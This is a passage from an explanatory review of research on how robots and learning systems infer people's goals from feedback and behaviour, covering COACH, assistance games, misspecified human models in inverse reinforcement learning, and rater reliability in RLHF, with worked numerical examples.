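The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. An earlier algorithm called TAMER, which treats feedback as a sample of a fixed reward function, learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up in stages. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. After a burst of rewards had taught it to stay still near the ball, a single further reward made it move, because one reward was less than the algorithm had learned to predict.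 One of the researchers did all the training, so the robot test doesn't show how well COACH works with an untrained user.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks that learn from raw images in Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that the original algorithm wrongly ignores the discount factor γ. If a robot can get coffee worth 1 now or tea worth 2 in two steps, and γ is 0.5, the tea's discounted value is only 0.5, so the robot should take the coffee. When a trainer gives these rewards as feedback, COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes for the tea.

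Shah and colleagues corrected this and proved that the new version converges whether people give rewards for outcomes, say only whether an action was right, or comment on improvement. That is useful because a robot can't know in advance which kind of feedback its owner will give. The proofs assume that each person sticks to one kind and applies it consistently.

### A robot that settles the goal in one round

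Lazarski and Fisac resumed the dispute over pedagogic robots in July 2026 with *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They study assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and argue that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what they want. Their pragmatic robot corresponds to Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot.

In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The wide shape needs two more blocks beside the base, while the tall shape needs one beside the base and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

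Someone who wants the wide shape has to put their block beside the base. A literal person who wants the tall shape might put it in either place. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is b, then after seeing a block beside the base, a literal robot raises its probability to at most

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 20%, this is only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. The robot also completes the tall shape if the person starts with a block on top. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it, whatever they choose.

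The pragmatic robot assumes that people anticipate a literal robot's response. Suppose each correct block earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, and the person expects a literal robot with a β of 1. The person's choices then have these values:

| Person's block | Wants the wide shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the base | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now does better to put their block on top, because that is less likely to be misunderstood. A block beside the base therefore suggests the wide shape, and the pragmatic robot responds by adding another beside it. The robot's confidence depends on β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. It gives the wide shape a probability of 95% if β is 10, but only 53% if β is 3.

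Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy when each goal has its own signalling action and signalling carries no penalty. Checking this condition and computing the strategy take little time, whereas assistance games are usually too hard to solve while a robot is running. They evaluated the method by calculation, without human participants.

They reply to Milli and Dragan that, even if its model of people is wrong, a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. The block example supports this, since a person who knows the convention can get either shape. But it also shows that a pragmatic robot can do worse than a literal one when people are literal. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, as the robot assumes, and everyone avoids obvious mistakes. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right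 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right with people who signal, but only 60% of the time with literal people, because half of those who want the tall shape start beside the base. It does better overall only if more than half of people signal. If 70% do, it is right 88% of the time.

That answers the worry about the worst case if control matters more than average success with people who aren't thinking about the robot. It doesn't explain why the pedagogic robot gained nothing from real people who were trying to teach. The new theorem can't apply to that experiment, because it requires a separate first move for each goal, and the coloured grid had eight reward functions but only four directions to move. The argument about control also holds only if people know the convention or can learn it. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one might start on top the next time.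 A team could test this by letting people build with the robot several times.

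## Inferring what people want from a wrong model of how they act

In the video game Lunar Lander, the player steers a falling spacecraft and tries to land it gently between two flags. Beginners play as if gravity were weaker than it is, and they often crash before reaching flags that are off to one side. An observer who assumes that beginners understand the physics and only make random mistakes will misjudge where they wanted to land.

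The size of the error is easy to calculate for a craft that drifts sideways with its engines off:

distance travelled = sideways speed × √(2 × height / gravity)

With its engines off, the craft falls from 80 metres under the Moon's gravity of 1.6 metres per second squared, moves sideways at 5 metres per second, and lands 50 metres away. A player who believes gravity is 0.8 expects it to land 71 metres away. If the flags are 71 metres away, this player will leave the engines off and land 21 metres short. A system that combines the noisily rational model with the real physics will infer that the player was aiming for a spot 50 metres away. Watching more flights makes the system more confident in this wrong answer, because the player makes the same error every time. Researchers use the term misspecification for this mismatch between the assumed model of a person and the person's real behaviour.

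### Working out the player's physics

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people act sensibly given their own idea of how the world works. Its program first uses people's actions in tasks with known goals to find the physics under which those actions would have been good choices. It can then use that physics to infer the goals behind other actions. In the drifting example, one flight towards flags 71 metres away shows that the player believes gravity is 0.8. If the same player later starts a drift that will end 30 metres away, the program can infer that they are aiming for a spot about 42 metres away.

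The real game has no such simple formula, so the program estimates the Q-values of the possible actions under each candidate physics and then applies the noisily rational formula. The best candidate is the one that makes the recorded key presses most probable. A single task isn't enough, because a physics in which every key leads straight to the target would explain any behaviour. Each player therefore flew to nine landing sites, five times each. The researchers compared 100 random settings of the seven numbers that control the game's physics. The speed of the game mattered far more than the other six, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one.

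Next, the program helped people play. When a player pressed a key, it inferred where they expected the craft to go and chose the action that would bring the real craft closest to that. Twelve people played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With help, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less. The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. The program had used earlier players' flights to learn what physics each player expected, and a later check on the player's own flights gave the same result. A robot could therefore start by assuming that each new user holds a false belief many people share, then check this against the user's own behavior.

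The study doesn't prove that the players misunderstood gravity. Someone who understood it but couldn't react in time would also play better in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version of it. The help could work in any of these cases, but an inference about the player's goal might be wrong. If a player with slow reactions had plenty of time to aim, correcting for a false belief about gravity that they don't hold would put the inferred target too far away.

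The researchers tested goal inference only in simulation, on a 7 by 7 grid where the simulated user had mixed up the direction keys. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover what the user wanted, but it succeeded once the program had learned the mix-up from tasks with known goals. Learning the goals and the user's beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

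### One landing with several explanations

Learning a person's goal and beliefs at once is hard because different combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Each row below describes a player who leaves the engines off and lands 50 metres away.

| Gravity the player believes in | Where the player wants to land |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 50 metres away |
| 0.8 | 71 metres away |
| 0.4 | 100 metres away |

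Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation doesn't rule out any goal. A planner, in their terms, is whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. A machine that has to act for this person also has no safe choice, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

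When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the player has no goals and happens to press these keys. Another is that the player enjoys each key press for its own sake. A third is that the player hates every key they press and always picks the worst option. Once a program describes the player's behaviour, adding any of these explanations takes only a few more lines of code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation takes much more code because it has to specify how strong each bias is. How simple an explanation is also depends partly on the programming language.

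Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that any explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. If a player wants to land between the flags and tries to do so, the same flights fit a player who hates landing there and always tries to do what they hate. People would reject the second explanation because they assume that others are fairly good at getting what they want, and that few of them want to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that any method for inferring goals needs some. Reddy and colleagues made one when they told the players where to land and assumed that the players were trying to land there.

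### Learning biases from data

An engineer might hope to avoid choosing a theory of human error by letting a neural network learn how people plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people on 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, took detours to avoid them, or misjudged how often a move would fail. Each type had a version with random noise in its choices and one without.

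The network was trained in two ways. In the first, it received the goals behind 7,000 of the 8,000 recorded behaviours and had to infer the rest. In the second, it received no goals but started as a copy of a perfect planner, which builds in the assumption that people are roughly rational. The table shows the share of the maximum reward, averaged over the types, that a machine would earn for the simulated people if it acted on the inferred goals.

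| Program's model of the person | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from some known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning, then learns | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues describe their results as mixed. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program reached 98%, and the learning networks scored about ten points lower because they planned only approximately. The researchers conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favorable to learning, because the exact planner did very badly with noisy people. But without noise, learning was no better than assuming perfect planning. Biased people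 still ended up at the best square in most cases, and a machine needs little more than that square's location. Much of the gain therefore came from adapting to noise, although the method with known goals also coped well with noisy people who gave in to temptation.

Without known goals or a copy of a perfect planner to start from, the network earned only 2.6% of the maximum, yet it predicted what people would do on new grids better than any other version. For people who planned perfectly, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, and an extreme case of the gap seen with the drink tins between predicting behaviour and inferring goals.

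### When a bias reveals more

If the system knows a person's bias, the bias can make their goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a driver who has to merge into traffic. Drivers who plan far ahead all merge between the same two cars, however much they care about speed, so the system can't tell from their driving how much they care. Short-sighted drivers who care a lot about speed try to overtake by leaving the road, while other short-sighted drivers merge. In a simulation with four possible reward functions, the system typically gave the true one a probability of 25% when the driver planned seven steps ahead, which is no better than guessing. The probability was 44% when the driver planned five steps ahead and 50% when the driver planned three.

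The researchers also tested eight kinds of irrationality on small random tasks. At the right strength, all but one, a distorted sense of gains and losses, revealed more about the person's rewards than perfect rationality did. Random mistakes can also help. Someone who always takes tea reveals only that they like it more than coffee, but if they take coffee 27% of the time and β is known to be 1, the observer can work out that the difference in value is 1.

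These benefits depend on the observer having the right model. When it treated people with other biases as noisily rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't take a larger one further away into account. An observer that assumes the person is noisily rational treats this as evidence that the two rewards are almost equally good. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. These results come from simulations, with far simpler biases than a real person's.

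### How accurate the model has to be

No model of people will be exact, so an engineer needs to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The paper describes a reward function by one or more numbers, θ, such as the position of the landing site, and measures the error in the model by the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts.

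The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a throttle anywhere between 0 and 1. Take any model, any set of recorded actions and any small number ε. There is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but for whom

(inferred θ − true θ)² ≥ ¼ × (largest possible difference in θ)²

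(The paper has ½ instead of ¼, but if the inferred value is in the middle of the range, it can't be that far from the true one.)

Suppose a player sets the throttle to 0.7317, and under the model this setting is three times as likely if they want the right-hand site as if they want the left-hand one. But players who want the left-hand site actually choose settings within 0.00005 of this value 30 times as often as the model predicts. The correct odds are then about 10 to 1 in favour of the left-hand site. If the model's probability density at that setting is 0.5 for players who want the left-hand site, the habit adds only about 0.004 to the KL divergence between their actual behaviour and the model's predictions. That is a tenth of the divergence that results when a model predicts a choice 73% of the time and people make it 60% of the time.

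Real people are unlikely to have such a habit, because the theorem relies on one constructed from the recording to affect exactly the recorded actions. The player in the example would choose a setting in that tiny range only about 0.15% of the time, so a second recording would probably not mislead the model in the same way.

The encouraging theorem averages over the recordings a person might produce:

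expected (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. When the logarithm of any action's probability is plotted against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. It can therefore have only one peak, so an action that becomes less likely as θ increases can't become more likely again as θ increases further.

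The bound holds because the inferred θ is the one that best fits the data. With plenty of data, it can fit better than the true θ by at most the KL divergence. If the curves bend sharply, two values of θ that fit this similarly must be close together. Hong and colleagues require log-concavity of both the person and the model, and one step of their proof treats an average over the person's real choices as a KL divergence, which it generally isn't. The argument given here is simpler and requires log-concavity only of the model, which an engineer can check.

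Suppose someone values tea 1 unit more than coffee. A controller that assumes β = 1 predicts that they will choose tea 73% of the time, but they choose it 60% of the time. After many observations, it infers a difference of 0.41, so the squared error is 0.35. If the controller allows only differences between −3 and 3, c is 0.045 and the bound is 1.8, which is correct but loose. If it allows differences between −10 and 10, c is far smaller, because people with very strong preferences all behave almost identically. The condition still holds, but the bound is about 1,800, which is useless because the squared error can't exceed 400.

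The condition can also fail outright. In Hong and colleagues' example on a 3 by 3 grid, moving up is the best choice if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A move up therefore supports two separate ranges of θ, and a slight error in the model could make the system pick the wrong one.

### From grids to human pilots

Hong and colleagues tested the encouraging theorem in three small grid worlds. Simulated people could walk past lava to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer one worth 1. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about later rewards. For each bias, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the system had to infer the position of the landing site. The simulated pilots either had false beliefs about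 the thrusters or had not finished learning to fly.

Ten people from the researchers' own university then played the game. The researchers trained a network to imitate their pooled flights and treated it as the true human pilot. They then gave the system models of this pilot that mixed the imitation with a near-perfect pilot in different proportions. The larger the imitation's share, the more accurately the system inferred the landing site.

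This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the system had to infer only one number and each improvement moved its model directly towards the right answer. A real team might correct its model for people's false beliefs about gravity but not for their slow reactions. If the two errors had partly cancelled out, the correction would make the inferred goal less accurate. Hong and colleagues write that better models will steadily improve the inferred rewards, but their theorem guarantees only that the upper limit on the error falls.

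### Harmless and harmful errors

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in the model are harmless when the system has unlimited data. They judged an inferred reward function by how it ranks policies (rules for what to do in each situation). The table shows their results for a system that uses the noisily rational model.

| How the person differs from the model | What the system can still infer |
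|---|---|
| Different β | The correct ranking of all policies |
| Different choice rule, but the best action is always the most likely | The best policies, though perhaps not the ranking of the others |
| Different discount factor | No guarantee |
| Different beliefs about the effects of actions | No guarantee |

A model that assumes people always act optimally can't account for any mistake they make. With unlimited data, a wrong β only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking. But overestimating β can still do harm when a robot has only a few observations, as a robot in someone's kitchen usually does.

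*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether a nearly correct discount factor leads to nearly correct rewards. It measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. With almost any standard behavioral model, even the smallest error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions can leave the inferred rewards at least 0.5 from the true ones, which means the two are nearly unrelated.

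Suppose a pilot doesn't care whether the craft hovers high or low and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the system assumes 0.91. The system could explain the pilot's indifference by a reward of 910 for moving up and a penalty of 90 for every later step spent high up. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalties add up to 90 × 0.91 / 0.09 = 910, which cancels the reward. With the pilot's true discount factor, they add up to only 90 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 810. A machine that used these rewards with the true discount factor would therefore value moving up at 100, and might give up a landing site that the pilot prefers.

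Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derive an upper limit on the KL divergence that is proportional to the error in the discount factor. Both results can be true because the pilot's behaviour changes very little when the discount factor goes from 0.9 to 0.91, while the reward functions that fit that behaviour include some very strange ones. The limit is too loose to be much use in practice. With six actions and rewards between −1 and 1, it allows a divergence of 13 for this error, far more than any useful model would have.

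Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, including the noisily rational one, can guarantee good inferences after an arbitrarily small change in behaviour. If β is 1 and someone values tea at 0.01 more than coffee, they choose tea 50.25% of the time. With the opposite preference, they choose it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This reversal hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly could behave the same way.

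### Options the person didn't have

A system can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showing that such errors are sometimes catastrophic.

Suppose a game has three landing sites, and a player values the left one at 2, the middle one at 1 and the right one at 0. The key for steering left is broken, so the player can reach only the middle and right sites and, with β at 1, lands in the middle 73% of the time. A system that doesn't account for the broken key compares the player's true values with a wrong set, in which the middle is worth 2 and the left is worth 1. Each landing in the middle multiplies the odds of the wrong values by 2.7, and landings on the right don't change them. After three landings in the middle, the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of the wrong values.

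If the system's model accounted for the key, three landings in the middle would give odds of only 1.7 to 1. Each landing on the right would shift the odds by a factor of 2.3 against the wrong explanation, because someone who loved the middle would rarely land there. The system would eventually reach the right explanation instead of assigning more and more probability to the wrong one, as it would if its model left out the key.

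### People who compare answers

The same problems arise when developers train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Raters who prefer longer answers may value the extra detail or may be mistaking length for quality, and it's impossible to tell which from the comparisons alone. An error in β is also no longer harmless if the true β varies between comparisons.

Suppose raters hurry through medical answers, with a β of 0.5, but compare jokes carefully, with a β of 3. If one medical answer is better than another by 1, raters choose it 62% of the time. If one joke is better than another by 0.5, they choose it 82% of the time. A system that assumes a β of 1 for both will infer a difference of 0.5 between the medical answers and 1.5 between the jokes. It will therefore treat the difference between the jokes as three times as large as the medical one, when it is half as large.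 Adjusting β for each comparison, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes, could reduce this error. But it requires a separate estimate of how reliable the rater is, and it can't correct an error that a careful rater makes every time.

### Which goals to consider

Hong and colleagues are optimistic about better models of people, while Skalse and Abate expect it to be very difficult to guarantee accurate inferences. They differ mainly in their assumptions about which reward functions are possible. Hong and colleagues assume that a single θ fits the data best, and their encouraging theorem also requires different values of θ to produce clearly different behaviour. In their version of Lunar Lander, θ is the position of the landing site, so the possible reward functions don't include one that gives a pilot 910 points for moving up. Skalse and Abate object that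 several reward functions usually fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity holds.

They also object to measuring errors by the distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not what the person wants, while two sets of tiny rewards can be close together and represent opposite preferences. This objection matters less when θ is the position of a landing site, because an error of 5 metres is easy to interpret.

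Skalse and Abate accept that some of their negative results might disappear if the system considered fewer reward functions. But the true one has to be among those considered, and observation alone can't confirm that it is. For a robot arm that helps someone reach one of two boxes, a short list of goals is reasonable, and a better model of the user's errors will probably help. A household robot that tries to learn what someone wants in life generally has no such list. It would do better to treat the goals it infers as provisional and ask before acting on any goal where a mistake would have serious consequences.
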